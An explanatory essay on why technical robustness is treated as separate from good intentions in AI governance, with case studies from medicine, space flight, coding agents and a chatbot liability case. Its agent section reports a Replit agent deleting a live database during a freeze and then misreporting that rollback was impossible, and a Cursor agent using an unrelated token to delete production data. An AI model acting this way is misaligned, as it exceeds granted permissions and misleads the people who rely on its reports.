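# Technical robustness as a requirement separate from good intentions in AI safety

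## What does it mean to say that good intentions are not enough?

An AI system is technically robust if it keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings differ from what its builders expected, whether by chance or because somebody is attacking it. Policy documents often treat robustness as a separate requirement from building and using AI for good ends. They do so because people who mean well can still build a system that hurts someone if they do not know how to make it do what they intended.

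The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) is an early official statement of this reasoning. It was published in December 2018 by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel of academics, industry representatives and members of civil society organisations that the European Commission had set up that June. The draft divides "trustworthy AI" into two components. The first is "ethical purpose", which means that the development, deployment and use of AI should respect fundamental rights, existing regulation and core principles such as doing no harm. The second is that the system should be technically robust and reliable, because "even with good intentions, a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm."

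A few pages later, the group wrote more bluntly that "mere good intentions are not enough." It asked developers, deployers and users to make their systems as robust as they technically can, so that AI does no unintentional harm even where the ethical purpose is respected. The group had in mind cases in which the ethical purpose is fully respected and harm happens anyway. If such cases exist, technical robustness can prevent harm that an ethical purpose alone cannot.

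Technical mastery, a phrase adapted from the group's own, is the builders' ability to make a system do what they intend in the conditions where people will use it. As an example of its absence, the draft notes that a small change in some values of the data can lead a neural network, the kind of layered statistical model behind most modern AI, to confuse a school bus with an ostrich, which nobody who built it wanted. Smuha (2019), a lawyer who coordinated the group's work, gave a further motive for the guidance in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*: reports of ethically problematic behaviour by people working with AI were increasing, and these people often acted involuntarily or in ignorance.

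### How the wording changed in 2019

During six weeks of public consultation, more than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. The final version followed on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises its three components, one more than the draft had: trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

The extra component came from separating law from ethics and has little to do with robustness. According to Smuha, many commenters complained that the draft mixed the two, which could look like "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles in place of binding rules. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the group split the old "ethical purpose" into a legal component and an ethical one.

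The robustness component also became social as well as technical, and the word "mastery" disappeared. The reason given in the final text is that "even with good intentions, AI systems can cause unintentional harm." The draft attributed harm to people's lack of skill, while the final text attributes it to AI systems and leaves the cause open. This fits the addition of social robustness, which *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Pratesi and Straccia's close summary of the final text, explains as due consideration of the context and environment in which a system operates. For example, a translation app could work exactly as its makers designed it and still do damage in a courtroom where nobody checks the output. It would be hard to blame that on the programmers' lack of skill.

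The broader wording is less informative, though, because cars, medicines and ladders can also cause harm despite good intentions. The draft's claim was more specific because it identified a lack of skill, which a builder can do something about.

In the final text the group also called each component necessary but not sufficient. A well-meant system that breaks easily is therefore not trustworthy, and neither is a robust system that serves a bad purpose. This does not make the components independent, and the group did not claim that they are. Pratesi and Straccia report that the text describes ethical and robust AI as closely intertwined. One of its four ethical principles, the prevention of harm, requires systems to be technically robust, so robustness is both a separate component and part of the ethical one.

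This wording is a compromise among 52 people with different interests. The group adopted it by consensus and every member signed, but with a note on the first page that members did not necessarily agree with each statement. The guidelines are not binding, although a recital of the EU AI Act, the Union's later law on AI, cites them and paraphrases their robustness requirement.

### What the requirement contains

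Below the three components, the final text lists seven requirements that are more concrete, including "technical robustness and safety". The draft had ten and listed robustness and safety separately. The merged requirement covers resilience to attack, security, a fallback plan, general safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.

Resilience to attack concerns weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, for instance by slipping bad examples into a system's training data. A fallback plan sets out what the system does when it runs into trouble. The High-Level Expert Group on AI suggested in its draft that the system could switch from a statistical procedure to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before it continues. Reproducibility means that independent evaluators can repeat and confirm a result. The group warned that this is hard with many AI systems because they are complex and opaque,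 do not always give the same output twice, and depend heavily on the conditions of their training.

In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned the requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. It asks developers whether they had a team attack the system on purpose, whether they planned for faults by running a duplicate or parallel system, and whether they have a way to decide when a modified system needs a new review. Developers fill it in themselves, and the group expressly did not guarantee that a system that passes is trustworthy.

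Five words recur in discussions of this topic, and people use them loosely. They are easier to tell apart with a hypothetical example, such as a car camera that reads speed-limit signs and sets the cruise control to match.

**Accuracy** is the share of outputs that are correct. If the camera passes 1,000 signs and reads 980 correctly, its accuracy is 98 per cent. This figure doesn't show which 20 signs it misread, and misreading signs outside schools can be more dangerous than misreading them on empty motorways.

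**Reliability** means performing as required, repeatedly, under stated conditions. If the maker specifies daylight, dry weather and standard national signs, a reliable camera reads the same sign correctly every day in those conditions. Two cameras can both be 98 per cent accurate but differ considerably in reliability. One misreads the same 20 signs on every trip, so the maker can correct them from a map. The other misreads any sign about one time in fifty, and the driver never knows when to expect an error.

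**Robustness** means performing acceptably when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. For a camera that reads road signs, these differences could include snow on the sign, a low sun behind it, or a foreign typeface. The OECD's AI principle *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* similarly describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. Performance can decline and still be acceptable. For example, a camera performs acceptably if it detects that it cannot read a snow-covered sign and hands the decision back to the driver.

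**Safety** is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment. It depends on the camera, car, driver and road together. Misreading a 30 sign as 80 is a nuisance if the camera only shows the number on the dashboard, but it may kill somebody if the camera controls the car's speed. The OECD standard is that systems should pose no unreasonable safety risk in normal use or in foreseeable use and misuse, so the maker also has to plan for drivers who stop watching the road.

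**Security** is protection against people who would tamper with the system. They might break into the car's software, corrupt the training pictures, or put a sticker on a sign so that the camera reads 80 where a human still reads 30. *Safety and Robustness*, a chapter of an online handbook, describes safety as protecting the environment from the system and security as protecting the system from the environment, and adds that safety requires security.

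The terms overlap, since the sticker is both a security problem and a test of robustness. Institutions also define them differently. The glossary of the High-Level Expert Group on AI's 2020 list extends reliability to cover a system's expected behaviour on inputs that were in neither its training nor its testing, so reliability there includes much of robustness. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, notes that evaluators often assess reliability through robustness. The online guide *Trustworthiness* reproduces the list of characteristics from the US standards institute NIST, which pairs reliability with validity and lists safety separately from security and resilience.

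It is useful to reserve "reliability" for performance within the stated conditions and "robustness" for performance outside them, because anyone who uses one word for both will eventually present evidence of reliability as evidence of robustness. For example, a system's success at reading a thousand signs in dry, sunny weather can support a claim that it is reliable in that weather, but not that it is robust in other conditions.

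### Whose intentions?

Good intentions here are the aim to benefit people and avoid harm. In the Guidelines, only the people who build and use AI have such intentions. The draft's chapter on ethical purpose concerns the purpose of "developers, deployers and users". Humans design the AI system, which, "given a complex goal", perceives its surroundings, interprets data and picks the actions that best achieve the goal. The goal comes from outside the system, and the group added that all AI of its day needed trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely.

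Even in 2018, the High-Level Expert Group on AI did not attribute purposes only to people. Its passage on hacking said that a hacked system will "purposefully follow a different course of action than its original purpose", although the new purpose is the hacker's. A footnote warned that a hypothetical general AI that builds improved successors of itself might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had carefully implemented them. The problem would then lie in what the system ends up pursuing, not in the designers' intentions. The group was most divided over the risks of general AI and of artificial moral agents, systems that make moral judgements on their own and act on them. Smuha recalls that members argued about these risks until the last hour of the last meeting before adoption.

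In this debate, "intention" can mean either the builders' purpose or the AI system's own aims. The second meaning may sound like a category mistake, because it is not obvious that software can aim at anything.

A system has an aim in a minimal sense if its behaviour tends towards a particular outcome across many different circumstances, and if it changes course when something blocks the way. A car's route planner is an example. If one road is closed, it finds another, and if that one is closed too, it tries a third. Saying that the planner aims at the quickest trip is a short and accurate way to predict what it will do next. It doesn't commit us to any view about whether the planner wants anything, understands anything or has a mind.

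A system's aims in this thin sense can differ from its builders' purpose, because the builders of a system that learns do not write its aims directly. They choose data and a score, and training favours whatever behaviour scores well. Suppose the makers of the speed-sign camera train it partly on drivers' complaints, meaning to catch misread signs. Drivers complain when the car slows down for no reason but seldom when it goes a little too fast, so the trained system might read doubtful signs as the higher number. Its behaviour would then tend towards few complaints, although its makers wanted the legal speed. The wording of the EU AI Act allows for the same difference. *Recital 74* ties accuracy and robustness to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, while an AI system, under the Act, works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", and an implicit objective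 may be one that nobody chose. Researchers call it misalignment when an AI system pursues aims, or accepts harms, that its developers did not intend.

"Good intentions are not enough" can be a claim about builders or about AI systems. As a claim about builders, it means that well-meaning people can produce a system that fails, which hardly anyone would deny. As a claim about AI systems, it means that a system whose own aims are good can still do harm because it is fragile or bad at its task. The second claim does not follow from the first, so it needs its own argument.

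The camera that minimises complaints can be judged differently depending on the point of view. For its makers, the failure is a lack of mastery, since they could not make the system do what they meant. Yet the system has not malfunctioned, because it is competently pursuing the wrong aim. Whether a failure counts as "unintentional" also depends on the point of view. The person who puts a sticker on the sign intends the misreading, but for the makers the crash is still an accident they failed to prevent.

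This raises three questions. The most basic is whether robustness really is separate from good intentions, since a builder who wants to avoid harm would presumably test the product and might count the testing as part of meaning well. The second is what evidence would distinguish failures of mastery from failures of intent, which can look identical from outside. In a failure of mastery, harm arises because the system or the people running it could not do what was meant, while in a failure of intent, a person or the AI system pursued a wrong aim or knowingly accepted the harm. The third is how to specify robustness and test for it. The draft's phrase was "as robust as possible", but the maker of the speed-sign camera would still have to work out how much snow that covers and how many misread signs are too many.

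## How does a well-meant AI system come to do harm?

The speed-sign camera is invented, but real systems whose purpose nobody disputes have caused similar trouble for hospitals, eye clinics, a space agency and the users of two coding tools. The harm arose in four ways: the patients differed from those in the builders' data, conditions in the clinic differed from those in the laboratory, parts that worked on their own failed in combination, or software had permission to do far more than its task required.

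### When the patients change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it is used on. The simplest kind can be explained with arithmetic. Suppose a test for a disease flags 90 per cent of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90 per cent of the people who don't (its specificity). The builders try it on 1,000 people at a specialist clinic, where 20 per cent have the disease. It correctly flags 180 of the 200 ill people and wrongly flags 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 180 of its 260 alarms, or 69 per cent, are right.

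A general hospital then adopts the test, and only 2 per cent of its patients have the disease. Among 1,000 of them, the test flags 18 of the 20 ill people and 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Now 18 of 116 alarms are right, which is about 16 per cent, although nobody has touched the test. In general, if prevalence is the share of people who have the condition,

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

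The test is 90 per cent accurate in both places, sorting 900 of every 1,000 people correctly. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see nothing wrong while its staff learned to ignore the alarm. For 69 per cent of alarms to be correct again at the lower prevalence, with the same sensitivity, the test would need a specificity of about 99.2 per cent.

This calculation holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. In practice they can change too, since patients in a new place may be ill in different ways. The best-known medical example involves several such problems at once.

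Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes so that staff can treat it sooner. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compares the model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, or 7 per cent.

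The main measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Epic model scored 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold that Wong, Otles and colleagues examined, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of all hospital stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only 12 per cent of the alerts were right, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group it was meant to help, but they were only 7 per cent of sepsis cases.

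The people at risk were patients whose sepsis the model missed and the nurses and doctors who responded to its false alarms. The number of patients harmed is unknown because the study measured the model's predictions, not deaths.

Distribution shift explains only part of this result. Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, blamed two choices Epic made during development. It identified sepsis from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can look good by predicting sepsis that a doctor has already spotted. When the Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted, the figure fell to 0.63. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis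 and its onset differently. Epic could have tested on many more patients with the same labels without finding the problem.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic provides cleaner evidence of a shift. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a significant jump in sepsis alerts even though the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled elective surgery. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions. By the arithmetic above, more sepsis on its own should make alarms more trustworthy, so these patients were presumably harder to assess.

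Epic replaced the model in 2022. The second version learns from each hospital's own past patients and, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of its alerts were correct, roughly twice the old version's share.

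The new model is a real improvement, but most of its alerts are still false. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, it correctly cleared 96 per cent of patients without sepsis, yet four in five alerts were wrong because only about 2 per cent of the patients analysed had the condition. The score threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or receive far too many alerts.

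Each hospital could have caught the original problem by running the model silently for a few months and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### What the laboratory left out

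A system can also read its intended inputs very well but be a poor fit for the place where people use it. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness unless the damage is caught early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60 per cent of people with diabetes every year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses sent away photographs of patients' eyes and could wait ten weeks for a result. Google built a system to give a result in ten minutes. In the laboratory it detected signs of the eye disease with more than 90 per cent accuracy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

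In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how a deep learning screening system fitted into nurses' work at eleven Thai clinics. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited the clinics, watched nurses carry out screenings and interviewed them. A separate, concurrent study measured the system's diagnostic performance.

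Google's engineers had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any picture too poor to judge safely. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. It referred those patients to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't take time off work. Some nurses thought the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes and spent time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload every picture, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said patients had waited since six in the morning while the clinic got through only ten people in two hours.

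The harm was modest: wasted journeys, lost wages and worry. It came from a safety feature, the system's refusal to judge blurred pictures. This is the sort of fallback that the European guidelines recommend, and it did protect patients from a wrong diagnosis. However, the designers had treated refusal as harmless. It nearly is in a laboratory, where a rejected image just drops out of the test, but in rural Thailand each rejection sent a person on a trip.

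A trial in a few ordinary clinics, with the clinics' own cameras, lighting and internet, would catch this problem, and that is how Google found it before wide deployment. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the protocol during the research. Eye specialists began to review rejected images together with the patient's records, and the system stopped automatically referring every patient whose image it rejected.

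The later diagnostic results are good. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, apparently the trial that ran alongside the fieldwork, covered 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020. With regional specialists checking each image, the system was 94.7 per cent accurate for disease that threatens sight. In India, more than 600,000 patients have now been screened with Google's algorithm. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a random sample of 4,537 and found that the algorithm detected 97.0 per cent of severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4 per cent of the rest. These figures are reassuring about diagnosis, but they are much less informative about the waits and travel costs that had harmed the Thai patients.

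### When every part works

In the examples so far, the harm could be traced to a faulty component, such as a badly labelled training set or an image filter that was too strict. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is known for describing cases in which no component is at fault. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that neither reliability nor safety implies the other. Engineers judge a component's reliability against its specification, whereas safety depends on how all the components behave together in their surroundings. If the specifications overlook an interaction, the system can crash even when every component meets its specification.

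Her example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense. NASA meant the lander to descend on its engines, touch down gently near the planet's south pole, and shut the engines off when sensors in its legs detected the touchdown. Engineers lost contact as it arrived in December 1999 and never regained it, so investigators could identify only the most probable cause of the failure.

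The legs unfolded while the lander was still high above the ground, and the jolt made the sensors give a brief false signal. Engineers knew this was normal for the hardware, but the software's requirements did not include it. The software stored the signal as a touchdown. When it began to act on touchdown readings, about 40 metres up, it cut the engines, and the lander fell the rest of the way. According to Leveson, neither the legs nor the software had failed, since both did what their specifications required.

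Nobody was hurt, but NASA lost the spacecraft and the science it was meant to do. A test of the legs and the software together would have exposed the fault. The engineers had run a leg-deployment test with the touchdown sensors wired incorrectly, and did not repeat it after correcting the wiring.

The lander as a whole was unreliable, because its job was to land, so this example shows only that reliable parts do not add up to a safe system. Leveson supports her broader claim with the example of a chemical plant that is reliable by any measure its owners use, because it consistently makes its product, but is unsafe because it leaks poison into the neighbourhood. A system can also be unreliable but relatively safe. Google's eye-screening system often failed to deliver a result in Thailand, but giving no result is much safer than giving a wrong all-clear.

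Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a hypothetical AI maintenance assistant. A search tool retrieves a relevant repair procedure that the company has since replaced, a language model passes it on as current, and a technician follows it because the answer looks official. Each step could pass a test on its own. The system also needs a check at the handover that compares the document's version with the latest one. Pan and colleagues also recommend new tests whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, because evidence about the old combination may not apply to the new one.

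### An agent with permission to act

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools to complete a task. A person can read a chatbot's bad advice and disagree with it, but an agent that makes the same error may have acted on it before anyone looks.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Replit intended the agent to build applications for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant no changes to anything live. Fortune (2025) reported from his posts that the agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. In posts that LatestLY (2025) reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the rollback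 did work.

Lemkin got the data back, so the harm to him was lost time and a bad fright. It could have been worse, because the agent's wrong answer about recovery might have led him to give up on the data. Press coverage emphasized the agent's statement that it had "panicked". The model produced that statement when Lemkin questioned it afterwards, so it is weak evidence about what led to the deletion.

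The practical cause is clearer. The agent could run the deletion during the freeze, so the freeze was evidently an instruction that no technical control enforced. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and that this "should never be possible". NDTV (2025) reported that he also offered Lemkin a refund and promised to investigate the cause. Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the deletion among failures by agents that had seemed capable in internal assessments.

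Nine months later, a similar accident hurt people who had never touched an agent. PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle records for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, it was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the sequence:

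1. The agent hit a mismatch in login credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
2. It searched for a means of doing so and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
3. The token also gave authority to delete volumes, and the agent used it. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

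The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had a record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote his post before the full recovery. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab later reported that the company had recovered all the data.

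The two accounts disagree about blame, and both writers have a business to defend. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations and that its backups sat in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, though Railway's set-up process did not make the option obvious, and that Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, which only appeared to be unavailable after the deletion. They agree on what matters most here, that the token was far too powerful for its job and that the interface the agent used carried out deletions immediately.

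Of the AI cases, this one is closest to Leveson's lander. Railway's programming interface received a valid token and a well-formed command and executed it, as it had for years with scripts written by human engineers. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's engineers had foreseen the danger of a hasty click but had not extended the protection to the programming interface, which was used mostly by programs. That design was sensible for scripts, but it became hazardous once an agent could use the interface on its own initiative.

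PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions already told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice and that limits have to be enforced through the tokens and the interface. The evidence supports him, at least for irreversible actions. A token limited to web domains would have stopped the deletion, and the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added to its programming interface would have reduced it to an inconvenience, even if nobody knew why the agent did it.

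## Is reliability a separate requirement, or part of meaning well?

Several of the accidents described above had a simple remedy that nobody applied: a few months' silent trial at each hospital that bought Epic's sepsis model, a repeat of the Mars Polar Lander's leg test, an access token with narrower permissions. Nobody suggests that the people responsible wanted to hurt anyone. But a critic could say that people who really wanted to avoid harm would have taken these precautions, so the fault lay in their intentions. If so, the High-Level Expert Group on AI counted one requirement twice when it separated technological mastery from good intentions.

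### Purpose and performance can come apart

The argument for treating reliability as a separate requirement is that a builder's purpose and a system's performance can each be good or bad, in any combination. Google's eye-screening algorithm in India combines a good purpose with high reliability. Epic's first sepsis model had an equally good purpose but was unreliable, missing most of the sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine.

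Suppose a police force with a bad purpose uses face recognition to identify people at peaceful but banned demonstrations so that it can arrest them. A thousand people attend one demonstration. If the cameras recognise 90 per cent of them, the system is reliable and the police have 900 names by evening. The same people come to the next demonstration after dark and wear masks. The cameras recognise only 20 per cent of them, so the police have 200 names.

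The system's engineers could respond by training it on masked faces and dim pictures, and by hardening it against make-up designed to confuse it. Each change would make the system more robust, and together they could put 700 more people in prison. In engineering terms the demonstrators are attackers, so making the system resilient to attack means making it better at resisting the people it harms. Kant made a similar point about people in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that self-control and calm reflection are useful qualities, but that they make a villain far more dangerous.

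A bad system is not necessarily better for being unreliable. If the cameras also scan 100,000 passers-by and wrongly match one in 200 to a wanted face, the police will have the names of 500 people who had nothing to do with the demonstration. Fewer false matches would protect these people, while better recognition of masked faces would only help the police catch more demonstrators. Whether an improvement does good depends on which errors it removes and what the police do with the result.

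These examples show that a system with a good purpose can still perform badly, but not that purpose and performance are unrelated. Builders who care about their users probably test more on average.

### Whoever wills the end

The critic's best argument also comes from Kant. He wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it that are in his control, insofar as reason decides his actions. Kant considered this true by definition, because willing a result already includes thinking of oneself as bringing it about, which is more than hoping that it happens. Elsewhere in the book he says that a good will is not "a mere wish" but the summoning up of every means in our control.

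Imagine a hospital manager who says she wants a model to detect sepsis early. She knows she can't tell whether it will without testing it on the hospital's own records, and she has the staff and money for a test. She skips it because the launch date is near. On Kant's account, she has wished for early detection without fully willing it, and her good intentions are defective even if her concern for the patients is real.

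This is persuasive about the manager, and it rules out the excuse that she meant well. But the principle has conditions, which Lee states as a logical formula in *Kant on the Hypothetical Imperative*. Reason must control the person's actions, and the means must be both indispensable to the end and in the person's power.

People often fail the condition about reason. Someone who wants to give up smoking and still buys cigarettes is inconsistent, but it would be harsh to conclude that the wish to stop was never sincere. Kant classed the rules for choosing means as rules of skill, separate from the commands of morality. His remark about mere wishes therefore supports the critic better than the more famous principle does.

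A bigger difficulty is that Kant's principle applies to someone who knows that a certain action is the only way to get the result. He adds that willing the end does not supply this knowledge. In his example, a person who wants to divide a line accurately into two equal parts has to draw two arcs from its endpoints, but they learn this from geometry. Similarly, caring more about patients would not teach a software developer that hospital billing codes are a poor guide to who has sepsis. Such knowledge is a large part of technical mastery.

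The critic can reply that the developer should have found out. Philosophers discuss this as culpable ignorance. The usual approach, which Holly Smith set out in the 1980s, is to look for an earlier choice that left the person ignorant. She called it a "benighting act". A doctor who stops reading medical journals might miss a warning about a treatment and later give it to a patient without knowing that it is harmful. If the doctor is to blame, it is at least partly for the decision to stop reading.

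Philosophers disagree about when people are to blame for acting in ignorance. Gideon Rosen has argued that they are to blame only if their ignorance traces back to something they did knowing it was wrong. On this view many sloppy builders are innocent, because it never occurred to them that they were being careless. Others think that failing to notice what a competent person would notice can be blameworthy in itself. Rosen's view seems too lenient for professionals, who take on a duty to know their field when they offer their services. But even on the stricter view, being to blame for ignorance is not the same as having a bad purpose.

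There are therefore two kinds of neglect. A builder who knows a test is needed but skips it to save money fails in intent, because this comes close to knowingly accepting the harm. A builder who doesn't know the test is needed fails in mastery, and may also be to blame for that.

### The careful builder who fails

Reliability is a separate requirement from meaning well, because a builder who takes every reasonable care can still produce an unreliable system. Suppose a hospital took that care in the autumn of 2019. It ran a sepsis model on its own patients without showing staff the alerts, chose an alert threshold to suit those patients and trained its nurses. When COVID-19 arrived a few months later, the number of alerts jumped, as it did at real hospitals. The hospital could not have tested the model on COVID-19 patients beforehand, because nobody had yet described the disease.

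Kant wrote that a good will still shines "like a jewel" and has its full worth in itself, even if it achieves nothing despite its greatest effort. He would find nothing wrong with the hospital's intentions. That may be the right way to judge the staff, but good intentions don't help a nurse who is answering false alarms.

Diligence makes reliability more likely, but careful makers can also release an unreliable system through ordinary bad luck. Suppose a fault makes a speed-sign camera misread one sign in 10,000, at random, and its makers test it on 5,000 signs. The chance that the fault never shows up is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 per cent. Most equally careful makers would therefore miss the fault and release the camera, while the rest would find it and perhaps fix it. A careless maker who tests nothing might happen to build a camera without the fault.

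The critic might answer that a truly careful builder would not release a system that could still fail, but that standard would also rule out every car and medicine. It is more reasonable to expect careful builders, who know that their tests can miss things, to keep watching the system after release and have a way to switch it off. This requires more diligence from the builders, but the camera could still misread a sign before anyone switched the system off.

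### What the study of trust adds

Management researchers have a more detailed vocabulary for this. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed earlier work on why people in organisations trust one another and identified three qualities of the trusted person:

- **Ability** is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be a poor choice to telephone an important customer.
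- **Benevolence** is the extent to which that person is believed to want to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any selfish profit motive.
- **Integrity** is the perception that the person keeps to principles which the one who trusts finds acceptable.

They wrote that each quality "may vary independently of the others", and explained that the qualities are separable but can still be related. In their example, a mentor who wants to help a younger colleague is kind but lacks ability. The mentor may not know who in the company should hear about what, and can seriously harm the colleague's career.

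The distinction between benevolence and integrity is especially useful here because "good intentions" usually covers both. The hospital manager who skips the trial may be fully benevolent towards patients. But if her hospital has promised to check every new tool before using it, she lacks integrity, which Mayer and colleagues judge partly by whether people's actions match their words. This distinction explains why the dispute about careless builders is hard to settle, because one side is thinking of the builders' concern for others and the other of their conduct. It also shows why reliability alone is a poor sign of good character. Mayer and colleagues point out that a person can be perfectly consistent in acting selfishly. Similarly, the police force's cameras would be just as reliable if they were used for a worse purpose.

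They also expected people to learn about these qualities at different speeds. Early in a relationship, people can judge a newcomer's integrity from what third parties report, but evidence of benevolence builds up only as the two people deal with each other. This is a theoretical proposal about people at work, and it needs adjusting for companies. A software supplier is being paid, so its benevolence "aside from an egocentric profit motive" is difficult to observe. Its ability is easier to check, if the check covers the right domain. A supplier's success with hospital billing software is little evidence that it can predict sepsis.

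### Whether the company took care

In negligence cases, courts decide who pays for an accident by comparing the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. They often don't know what anybody intended, and good intentions don't excuse a defendant who failed to take reasonable care.

A small Canadian case applied this standard to a chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for a flight to Toronto at the reduced fare for bereaved travellers. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights there and back, applied within the 90 days, and spent months seeking a partial refund. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot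 had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said a claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. The claimant does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, told customers. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

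Rivers reached this finding with almost no evidence about the care Air Canada had taken. The airline gave him no information about the nature of its chatbot. It also did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or have to check one against the other. In effect, he inferred carelessness from a wrong answer and the lack of any explanation for it. The finding might have been much harder to reach if the airline had produced records of testing the chatbot.

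The decision should not carry too much weight. Lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley's message to fellow legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. It is still a clear example of a company paying for a failure that nobody thinks it intended.

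### Whether the product was defective

Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

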